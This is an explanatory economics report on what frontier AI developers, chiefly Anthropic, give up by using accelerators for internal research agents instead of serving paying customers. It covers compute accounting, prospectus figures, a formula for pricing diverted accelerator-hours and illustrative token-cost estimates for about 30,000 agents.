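# The opportunity cost of running AI research agents instead of selling inference

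## What a frontier developer uses its accelerators for

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. They do this work on accelerators, which are chips for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. "Compute" usually means the work that a stock of these chips can do. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

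A frontier developer uses its accelerators to answer customers' requests, to train new models, and increasingly to run AI systems that do engineering and research work in-house. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An hour of accelerator time used for internal work cannot serve a customer, and the lost sale is an opportunity cost.

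### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output by some measure. Inference runs the model, with its weights unchanged, to produce output. Both use the same kind of arithmetic, so one chip can often do either.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text, code or images. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). During inference, the accelerators process the whole prompt together, then produce the reply one token at a time, with a further pass through the model's weights for each. The weights stay on the chips between passes, so a group of chips holding one copy of the model can work on many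 conversations at once, and each conversation takes up only a small part of the group's time.

The natural unit for measuring compute use is the accelerator-hour, but an old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, converting every chip's hours into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia GPU.

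### The uses of one fleet

Pre-training produces a new base model by training it to predict each next token in a vast body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. One run can occupy many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The accelerators must stay synchronized because each update depends on results from all of them.

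Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so Dean and Larsen count it as internal inference (inference that a developer runs for itself), along with evaluations and coding agents. Counting the attempts as training instead can substantially change the totals when a developer's compute is divided into training and inference.

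Researchers use experiments, which are smaller training runs, to decide what to put into the big ones. A team trains a small model twice, changing one part of the data or the algorithm the second time, and compares the results. Evaluations measure what a model can do, including whether it can do anything dangerous. They consist mostly of inference and can run for hours when the task is long.

External inference serves customers. Paying customers reach the models through apps, coding tools, or an interface that lets other companies' software call the model directly. Free users get a similar service and bring in no revenue at the time, though some subscribe later. The categories overlap here too. Dean and Larsen distinguish the portion of customer traffic that a developer later trains on, either directly or in paraphrase.

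Safeguard classifiers are models that check inference traffic for misuse. Their load grows with that traffic, so a developer that sells more inference also needs more compute to run them.

Some of the fleet is idle at any given moment. Dean and Larsen count three kinds of idle compute: hot spares (working machines kept ready to replace failed ones), downtime, and new racks that have not yet started work. Developers keep hot spares idle deliberately. In a run where ten thousand chips work in step, one broken chip can hold up all the others, which wastes more compute than keeping a spare.

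### What a research agent does all day

A research agent is an AI system that works with some autonomy on research or engineering tasks for its own developer. It uses a language model, which may be the same one that customers use. Ordinary software gives the model a task and tools, runs the commands it writes, and adds the results to the text it reads next. This cycle of commands and results may repeat hundreds of times before the task ends or a person steps in.

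Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new way of filtering training data would help. The agent finds and reads the code that handles filtering, writes the change, runs the tests and fixes whatever broke. It then launches two small training runs, one with the old filter and one with the new. If a run crashes early for lack of memory, the agent corrects a setting and restarts it. When the runs end, it reads the logs and writes up a comparison, and the researcher decides what to do. A junior engineer would spend the day on this assignment in much the same way, but the researcher can have a dozen copies of the agent work on a dozen filters at once.

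During that day, the agent uses both inference compute, to process all the tokens it reads and writes, and experiment compute, the accelerator time for its training runs.

An agent's experiments can use far more accelerator time than its inference. As an invented example, suppose a busy agent needs a tenth of an accelerator, because many agents share each copy of the model, and is busy for ten hours. Its inference uses one accelerator-hour. If its experiment consists of two training runs, each on 16 accelerators for six hours, the experiment uses 192. Cancelling the experiment would therefore free far more capacity for customers than stopping the agent's inference. Another agent might spend the day rewriting an internal tool whose tests run on ordinary processors, and it would use accelerators only for inference.

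The inference that agents need grows roughly in proportion to their number. If experiment compute stays fixed, however, many of the added agents have to wait for chips, and each contributes less than the one before. The chips may also differ. Those that run agents already produce tokens from a finished model, which is what customers pay for, so the developer could quickly switch them to external inference. Experiments may run on hardware that is less suited to serving customers.

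Company accounts tend to combine these uses. Anthropic's research and development costs cover compute for training and for research into new models, plus any internal use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the parts separately and link them. Each record of internal inference would list the research jobs launched by the agent, and each job's record would name the agent that started it. An auditor could then add up an agent's total cost, which the inference bill alone may greatly understate.

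### One pool, and the limits on moving it

The uses described so far all draw on the same stock of accelerators. The prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has also built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that places workloads on different chips at different cloud providers. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It says that customers want more compute than it has, and while that is true, giving an accelerator-hour to one use takes it away from another.

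The accelerators in a shared pool are not fully interchangeable. Anthropic runs Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, and each family needs its own low-level software, so porting a model from one to another takes engineers' time. That work is worthwhile for a finished model that will serve customers for months, but it may not be for a research prototype that will be discarded within days.

The network between the chips matters most for pre-training, where a slow chip or link delays the whole run. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's AI company built for its Grok models, has more than 220,000 GPUs of several types. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Musk leased all of it to Anthropic, which said it would use the capacity mainly to raise usage limits for Claude's customers. The headline attributes the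 lease to the mixture of chips, which "couldn't be used to train Grok", but the text calls the mixture only a possible key reason. Even so, the case illustrates that hardware poorly suited to a large training run can serve customers well.

Memory also limits how quickly a developer can switch accelerators between models. A model's weights must be in the accelerators' memory before it can produce a token, and the largest models need several chips to hold them. To run a different model on a group of chips, the developer has to replace the weights. *economics of claude 3 inference*, a LessWrong post about an older Anthropic model, gives a rough estimate of tens of seconds to minutes for this, unless the serving software can stream the weights in. The chips sit idle during the switch. Delays of that size would rule out switching models at every request, but they hardly matter to a developer that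 gives chips to its own agents overnight. If the agents run the same model that customers use, the developer doesn't have to reload anything.

Location limits training more than inference. Links between data centres are much slower than links inside one, so chips at two sites cannot easily work on the same training run. A conversation needs only one group of chips, so it can usually run at any site with spare capacity, though customers notice long delays and some require their data to stay in a particular country.

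Contracts could in principle restrict what a developer runs on rented chips. Tom's Hardware's deal-by-deal summary of the prospectus covers when Anthropic may exit each agreement and mentions no limits on the type of workload. Anthropic does warn investors about a supply risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it compute while competing with it, and they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports.

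Almost any cluster can run inference, but far fewer can host a large pre-training run, so compute moves more easily towards inference than away from it. It moves most easily between two kinds of inference. Switching compute between research agents and paying customers is therefore probably the technically easiest reallocation a developer can make within its fleet, at least for the compute that runs the agents.

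### Compute bought ahead

When these uses compete for accelerators, a developer cannot quickly add more, because data centres can take years to build. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. This leads to committed compute, which is capacity that a developer contracts for in advance and must pay for whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 on these terms, and further minimum sums to Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

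Long-range demand forecasts tend to be wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in the year but was on a path that could make it 80 times bigger (The Decoder, *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, 2026). The faster pace did not last, and third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). A developer that had ordered chips in the spring for 80-fold growth would probably now be paying for many that its customers did not need.

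Most of a developer's stock of accelerators is therefore fixed within a single quarter. Anthropic told investors that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", and that this was why revenue per dollar of compute rose when sales surged. A developer pays for committed compute regardless of demand, but it can still decide who uses the chips.

The stock can still grow a little at short notice if someone else has chips to spare. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus 1, agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity to Anthropic and began delivering it that month, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter and wrote that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term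 compute*). That is about half of the quarter's total compute expense given in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), though a smaller share of the actual computing because of the premium, so the exception is larger than the phrase "nearly fixed" suggests.

Anthropic has also tried to make its long-term orders more flexible. For the dedicated data centres it is starting to lease, it secures the buildings and power early and delays choosing chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the amended prospectus as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. This helps with capacity a year or two away, but a team that wants a thousand more agents next week has to rent chips at a premium, if any are available, or take them from another use.

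## How much compute developers keep for themselves

Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on its own work. According to its prospectus, the company paid $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and $2.38 billion of that, or at most 27%, went to serving paying customers. A year earlier, that share was at most 44%.

A prospectus is a better source than the leaks and outside estimates behind most discussion of AI companies' spending, because US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in it. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard warning that its contents are incomplete and may change. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

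### Dividing Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic sorts its costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is what it spends to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development covers the company's own work, and sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. All three include compute, so readers can't tell from total compute spending alone how much goes to each.

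Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of revenue and an estimate of the cost of free access to Claude from the total compute bill. It attributed the remainder to training, research and internal use. The percentages below are shares of the total bill.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
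| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The parts are bounds because an outsider can't tell how much of an accounting line is compute. Cost of revenue may include other things, such as customer support or payment fees, so it is an upper limit on what customers' inference cost. Subtracting an upper limit makes the remainder, $5.93 billion, a minimum. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would have been $6.57 billion, or 73% of the total.

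The free-access ceiling is the least certain number in the table. Tom's Hardware labels it an estimate and does not explain the calculation. For the first half of 2025, it almost equals the $120 million that Hindustan Times reported Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships. That would make sense if Anthropic books free use as a marketing cost, since free use can't have cost more than the whole category. By the first half of 2026, spending in that category had grown to $3.2 billion, mostly because partner fees rose by $2.7 billion. Subtracting that rise leaves about $0.5 billion, which is near the published ceiling but does not match it. The difference would change the research share by only one or two percentage points.

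More importantly, these are shares of money, which may differ from shares of accelerators. The bill covers infrastructure as well as chips, and Anthropic pays different rates for different hardware. Customers' requests use more than 27% of the accelerator-hours if they run mostly on older, cheaper chips, and less if they run on expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic does not publish accelerator-hours by use.

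Even with that caution, Anthropic clearly kept a growing share of its compute for itself. Between the two half-years, its compute bill grew 3.8-fold, the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold, and the remainder, for research and internal use, grew about fivefold. On these estimates, roughly 70 cents of every additional compute dollar went to Anthropic's own work.

Part of the explanation is that serving became much more efficient. Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving grew 2.3-fold, so Anthropic needed far less compute for each dollar of sales. Tom's Hardware infers that a capacity shortage also held down spending on serving, so the 27% is a poor measure of what customers would have bought.

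Those customers were waiting in the same months that research used most of the new capacity. The choice was not necessarily a mistake, because the compute not used for serving includes training models that customers pay for later, and some of it may run on hardware that Anthropic could not easily have switched to serving.

### The third quarter

The first-half split may be out of date because Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Financial Express gives the nine-month increase as $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, which matches the sum of the first-half and third-quarter figures.

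That total doesn't show how Anthropic divided the quarter's compute, and there are reasons to expect a different split. Short-term capacity made up about half the bill. If Anthropic rented it mainly to meet customer demand, the serving share probably rose, though the rented chips could also have freed older ones for research. The accounting also matters, because charging the premium to customers' inference would raise the serving share even if Anthropic used every chip as before.

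New models, by contrast, reduce the compute needed per task. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with its predecessor. Both figures combine lower prices with better efficiency, so the compute savings are probably smaller. A company with idle chips would spend less on serving as a result, but at Anthropic, customers who had been short of capacity may have used the freed compute.

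### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

The best-known breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is an outside estimate. Josh You of Epoch AI, working partly from press reports of the company's costs, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. He also estimated that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of the research compute, and that most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

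That puts OpenAI's research share at about 70%, inside the 66% to 73% that the subtraction gives for Anthropic in 2026. The match may be partly luck, since the two estimates use different methods and cover different years. OpenAI already kept most of its compute for itself in 2024, when coding and research agents did little of a lab's work. Training and experiments were enough to produce a large internal share, so a large share isn't evidence that agents are using the compute.

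More recent accounts exist for OpenAI, but they give less detail about how it used its compute. The journalist Ed Zitron reported on its audited statement for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. These payments don't show how OpenAI divided its compute between training and customer traffic, because Microsoft can host both. They also don't measure OpenAI's compute bill, because it buys compute from other companies and its payments to Microsoft have included a share of revenue.

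The split is harder to estimate for Google and Meta because their published capital spending also covers search, advertising, video and social feeds, as well as the capacity Google rents to cloud customers. Anthropic's total can be divided by subtraction because the company sells little besides Claude, but the same subtraction from Google's or Meta's capital spending would leave mostly spending on other businesses.

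A company that owns its data centres can also rent out its chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, trains its Grok 5 model at the newer site, Colossus II, while renting capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison. That is what SpaceX receives for chips it could have used for Grok, but the price doesn't show what fraction of its chips it rents out, or how xAI divides the rest between Grok's users and its own research.

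Renting accelerators also complicates comparisons between companies. SpaceX can count an accelerator it rents to Anthropic as external, while Anthropic can count the same accelerator as internal if it runs a research agent on it. Adding up published shares across the industry could therefore count that accelerator twice.

### The agents inside the research line

Even Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the $5.93 billion remainder is due to its research agents' inference and experiments, and the share could be small or large.

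The opportunity cost depends heavily on the missing number, the share of the remainder that went to the agents' inference. At 5%, that inference would have cost about $0.3 billion over the half-year, an eighth of what Anthropic spent on serving paying customers. At 20%, it would have cost nearly $1.2 billion, or half of that spending. Moving all of that compute to customers would increase external inference by the same proportions. The published split gives no reason to prefer either figure.

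Anthropic has given one direct indication of scale, stating in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, according to Financial Express, so the platform alone ran between five and six agents per employee.

The number of accelerators the agents occupy depends on how many agents share each one, which has to be assumed. If each busy agent needed a tenth of an accelerator, as in the invented example earlier, 30,000 agents would occupy 3,000 accelerators. That is a little over 1% of the GPUs at Colossus 1, one of the sites Anthropic rents. If each agent needed a whole accelerator, perhaps because Anthropic ran a very large model for them at high speed, they would occupy about 14% of that site's GPUs.

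Experiments could change the answer completely. If each of the 30,000 agents kept just eight accelerators busy with training runs, together they would use 240,000, more than all of Colossus 1. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't give every agent that much, and many agents edit code without launching any training. But the calculation suggests that the company has enough compute to run very large numbers of agents as long as it limits the experiments they start. It also means that even a precise count of agents is a poor guide to how much compute they use.

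Figures on code are a less direct measure of internal compute use. Besides Claude's 90% share of code contributions, the amended filing reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint (2026). Both figures suggest heavy internal use, since generating code with Claude takes compute.

Neither number can be converted into accelerator-hours. An agent may read a million tokens to change ten lines, or quickly produce a thousand lines of routine tests, so the amount of code contributed doesn't show how much compute was used. Agents also make it easy to write code that engineers would not otherwise have bothered with, so the 45-fold rise probably overstates the growth in useful work. The figures also don't separate engineers who direct Claude step by step from agents that work alone and can keep running overnight.

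The evidence for Google is similar. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of the new code at Google. The paper notes that AI tools are also widely used outside the labs, with 47% of developers in one industry survey using them daily. A high share of AI-written code is therefore too common to show that a lab has automated its research.

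### Internal against external inference

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. One is the distribution of a company's compute, including the split between internal and external inference. The metric compares the two, rather than tracking internal inference alone, because almost everything at a frontier developer is growing.

Suppose a developer's internal inference triples in a year. Agents may have taken over much of its research, but the company may also have hired more people, or its newer models may produce more tokens per task. If customers' inference also triples, the ratio of internal to customer inference stays the same, and general growth is the likelier explanation. If customers' inference grows by only half, the ratio doubles, as we would expect if the developer were automating its research.

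The ratio of internal inference to inference sold would help estimate the opportunity cost of running agents. A developer that uses one unit internally for every ten it sells could sell at most 10% more by stopping its agents, while one that uses one for every two could sell up to 50% more.

Most of the comparison's weaknesses come from its denominator, external inference. When customers want more than a developer can supply, external inference measures how much the developer chose to give them. Tightening usage limits would then raise the ratio even if the agents did the same work. A surge in sales could lower the ratio and hide real automation. Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics in combination, and here researcher headcount, the time researchers spend on different tasks and capital's share of research spending would help distinguish changes in automation from changes in sales.

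The ratio of internal to customer inference depends on what counts as internal. A developer that included the attempts made during reinforcement learning would report a high ratio even if no agent did any research. Use by sales or legal staff would also need a separate line. Accelerator-hours are a better unit than tokens for measuring opportunity cost, because a large unreleased model takes more accelerator time per token than the smaller models that many customers use. Token counts would therefore understate the compute used by agents running on such a model. Even in accelerator-hours, the ratio would leave out the agents' experiments, which a developer would have to report alongside it.

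None of this requires much new measurement. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution as relatively straightforward for companies to track. Developers already count tokens for customers who pay by the token, and could label and count requests from their own staff and agents in a similar way. Anthropic also has to divide the cost of its shared pool between customers and research before it can report a cost of revenue. Its accountants could extend this division by splitting the research part into agents, reinforcement learning and other uses.

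Outsiders can do less, but Chan and colleagues suggest that they start with public sources, citing You's work as an example. This method can separate research from serving, as it did for OpenAI, though a company's published costs are not nearly detailed enough to show its internal inference.

Developers may have good reasons to keep the ratio private. A competitor could use it to judge how far a rival had automated its research, or how much capacity the rival could move to customers in a price war. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest sharing some metrics only with auditors or key government decision makers. They also recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect developers only partly, because there are so few at the frontier. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the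 total to get the combined figure for the other two.

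## What an accelerator-hour costs when customers are waiting

A developer that knows how many accelerator-hours its agents use still has to put a value on each hour, and the rent on the chip is a poor guide. When customers are waiting, an hour spent on an agent costs the developer the revenue those customers would have brought in, which may be several times the rent, but the hour may cost nothing when nobody is waiting.

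### Opportunity cost, marginal cost, average cost and list price

Suppose a developer rents an accelerator for $3 an hour under a multi-year contract, and the chip can produce tokens each hour that would sell for $30 at the developer's published prices.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. In a widget factory, as Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains, it includes the raw material but not the land or the machines, which the owner pays for anyway. Marginal cost sets a floor under prices because the owner gains from any sale above it, even if the business as a whole is losing money. AI chips have very low marginal costs because the electricity they use, though substantial, costs little compared with the chips themselves. Their owners therefore keep them running and decide only what to run. In the example, one more hour on the rented chip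 costs the developer practically nothing.

Average cost divides a total bill by the units sold, so it depends on what goes into the bill. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27% of its hours, measured by spending, for paying customers. If the developer also uses 27%, spreading all its rent over those hours gives an average cost of about $11 for each hour sold. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to Anthropic's profit margin. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, but only about 55 cents if half of its research and development spending also counts as a cost of sales. OnlyCFO calls the half arbitrary. Counting some of it makes sense, though, because models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep paying for new ones. An investor needs this kind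 of average to judge whether the business is profitable, but it doesn't show what would change if one hour moved from research to customers.

The list price in the example is $30, but few sales bring in that much because some customers get discounts and cloud companies that resell the model keep a cut. Suppose the contribution, which is the revenue left after subtracting the costs that arise only because of that sale, is $15.

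The opportunity cost of an accelerator-hour is the value of its best alternative use. If the developer gives the hour to a research agent while a customer is waiting, it loses $15 of contribution, which doesn't appear on any invoice.

Microsoft described such a choice on an earnings call that Stratechery quoted in April 2026. Amy Hood, the finance chief, was explaining why growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had fallen short of expectations. She said Microsoft gives GPUs first to its own products, such as M365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, and Azure's customers get the remainder. If Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the two preceding quarters, she said, its growth figure "would have been over 40". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Microsoft's own workloads had higher gross margins and a higher lifetime value.

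Hood was explaining a disappointing result, so she had a reason to present it as a deliberate choice. Microsoft's "own" workloads also include products that it sells, and she did not say how much of the capacity went to research. Still, her account shows how a company can measure an opportunity cost by estimating the sales that the same chips would have brought in elsewhere.

### How to price a diverted hour

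An hour diverted from customers to an agent costs the lower of two amounts: the contribution that the next waiting customer would have brought in, and the price of renting a replacement hour at short notice. If the chip would otherwise have stood idle, the hour costs nothing. As a formula:

cost of a diverted hour = min(lost contribution, replacement price), or 0 if the chip would have been idle

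The lower amount counts because the developer can choose between renting a replacement chip and letting the customer go. In the example, if a replacement rents for $6 an hour, the developer can run its agent and still serve the customer, so the agent's hour costs $6. If no chips are available to rent, the hour costs $15. It also costs $15 if a replacement rents for $20, because the developer does better to let the customer go.

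The formula leaves out the $3 contract price because the developer owes it however it uses the chip. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer, and stopping all its research agents would not reduce those payments.

Over a longer period, some of the spending becomes avoidable. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX capacity on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it keeps some of that capacity only to run agents, the rent on that part is a cost of the agents. Contract prices also matter when a developer decides how much capacity to order.

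Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's compute commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. If many customers left, the opportunity cost of running agents would fall towards zero, but the bill for the chips would stay the same. Running agents would then look cheap when Anthropic was least able to pay for its compute.

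### The best split between uses

The cost of diverting an hour from customers to research agents depends on how many hours the developer has already diverted. The first hours might displace the least valuable requests, and later ones displace work that customers would pay more for. Each further hour of research tends to add less value, because the most promising experiments come first. The developer gets the most from its chips when the last hour in each use adds the same value. If the last hour of agent time adds $8 and another hour of serving customers would add $15, the developer should move hours to customers until the two values are equal.

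Anthropic similarly says it assigns its capacity to wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This is a sensible aim, but outsiders can't check whether the company achieves it, partly because the value of research is hard to estimate.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out the best split for a simpler case. A developer can often reach the same quality of answer either by training a model more heavily or by using more compute on each request, for instance by generating several answers and picking the best. Suppose that 1% more training compute saves 2% of inference compute. If the developer splits 300 units of compute equally, a 1% increase in training uses 1.5 more units and saves 3 units of inference, so the change is worth making. With 200 units for training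 and 100 for inference, the same change uses 2 units and saves 2, so this split is the best one.

More generally, let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that multiplying training by 10^β lets the developer divide inference by 10^α without changing quality. Every pair (10^(−βt) × T, 10^(αt) × I) is then equally good for the user. If T and I are the pair with the smallest sum, the derivative of that sum with respect to t is zero at t = 0. This gives αI = βT, so training should get a share α/(α + β) of the total. In the example, α is 2 and β is 1, so training gets two thirds.

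Epoch AI concludes that developers should spend roughly comparable amounts on training and inference, since the evidence it reviews puts α and β fairly close together. The argument covers only a model's final training and its use, leaving out experiments and research agents, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it assumes perfect foresight about demand. Anthropic's split is therefore not evidence for or against it. The method is still useful. The best shares depend entirely on what a small shift in compute would gain and lose, so a use with a very high average return may not warrant more compute.

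### Moving a tenth of Anthropic's research compute

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show $16.29 billion of revenue and at most $2.38 billion spent on compute to serve customers. That is an average of about $6.8 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. Anthropic spent another $3.2 billion on sales and marketing, mostly fees to partners that resell Claude. If those costs scale with revenue, each serving dollar brought in about $5.5 after sales and marketing.

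The calculation shouldn't subtract the cost of the compute used to serve customers. Anthropic has already paid for the chips, so moving them from research to serving adds revenue and partner fees but no compute cost.

Research, training and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the same six months. Moving a tenth of that, $0.59 billion, to customers would have brought in about $4 billion of extra revenue at the average of $6.8 per dollar of compute, or about $3.3 billion after partner fees and marketing. This estimate assumes that customers would have bought a quarter more at the same prices, because the move would have increased the compute that serves them by a quarter.

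Another published ratio, revenue per dollar of total compute, gives a much smaller answer. It rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. The ratio for the first half of 2026 was about $1.8, which would value the moved compute at only $1.1 billion. But total compute includes training runs that serve no customers, so the ratio greatly understates what an average hour of serving earns. It helps show whether revenue covers the cost of the whole fleet.

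### Why the next sale is probably worth less than the average one

The $4 billion is an average applied to a marginal question, and several things probably push the true figure down.

Flat-rate subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If Anthropic used the extra compute to raise subscribers' usage limits, it would earn nothing more at first, though fewer subscribers might cancel.

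Selling more can also require lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A price cut also applies to sales the company would have made anyway, so an extra sale adds less revenue than its price. If Anthropic had needed to cut all its prices by 10% to sell 25% more, its revenue would have risen by 12.5%, or $2.0 billion, instead of $4 billion. With a 20% cut, its revenue would not have risen.

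Demand also has limits. In June 2026 an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In the same article, the head of another company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. The slowdown could also reflect the shortage of compute, in which case it shows little about demand.

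Some sales are also worth less to the developer than the revenue they bring in. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A developer that diverts an accelerator-hour from such a customer may give up only revenue it doesn't want.

Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute its subscribers use. If they used half of the serving compute and brought in a fifth of the revenue, customers who pay by the token would have brought in nearly $11 per dollar spent on serving, compared with the $6.8 average. Giving the extra compute only to those customers could then earn more than the average for as long as they had unmet demand.

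A customer who hits a usage limit and leaves for a rival could also take away years of growing revenue. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out, so many lost customers might return.

### What a replacement would cost

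The price of replacement compute probably matters more than any of these adjustments. Anthropic doesn't publish how much more its short-term compute costs than its long-term contracts. If it costs twice as much, Anthropic could have kept its research running and rented a replacement for the $0.59 billion of compute for about $1.2 billion. By the formula above, that would be the opportunity cost, even if customers would have brought in $3.3 billion. The lost contribution would be the lower figure only if short-term capacity cost more than about five and a half times the contract price.

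If the gap were really that wide, Anthropic should have rented still more. It had the money, with about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, yet it told investors that customer demand exceeded its compute. Either it could find little more capacity to rent, or the next customer was worth much less than the average one, or both. Its filings don't show which. An accelerator-hour used by an agent cost the whole lost contribution if there was nothing left to rent, but closer to the short-term price if the next customer was worth much less.

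Anthropic still has room to replace some hours this way, since The Tribune reports that it expects its use of short-term compute to "continue to increase in the near term". Renting works for a planned increase in agent use, but a developer can't rent compute to cover a surge that lasts an afternoon, so it loses those hours' sales.

### Pricing 30,000 agents by the token

The accounts give a single value for all of Anthropic's research compute. To value the agents' inference alone, an outsider can estimate how many tokens the agents write and look up what customers pay per token. The following calculation is illustrative, since only the number of agents and the token prices come from published sources.

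Suppose each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents writes 50 tokens a second, all day. Together they write 1.5 million tokens a second, or about 130 billion a day. Opus 5.5 costs customers $20 per million output tokens, so the forgone sales are worth about $2.6 million a day, or $0.95 billion a year.

An agent also re-reads its earlier work after every command. Suppose it re-reads 50,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so at full price the re-reading would cost ten times as much as the writing.

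In practice, developers avoid most of this work through prompt caching. The server reuses the intermediate results from the last time it processed the text, and customers pay less for those tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the re-reading costs as much as the writing and doubles the total.

| Forgone sales, 30,000 agents (illustrative) | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
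| Tokens written only | $2.6 million | $0.95 billion |
| Plus re-reading, at a tenth of the input price | $5.2 million | $1.9 billion |
| Plus re-reading, at the full input price | $28.5 million | $10.4 billion |

The cached figure is the more realistic of the two that include re-reading, because a developer has strong reason to cache its own agents' work. But prices only approximate accelerator time. If the developer charges more for cached tokens than the compute for them costs, stopping the agents would free less capacity for customers than the table indicates.

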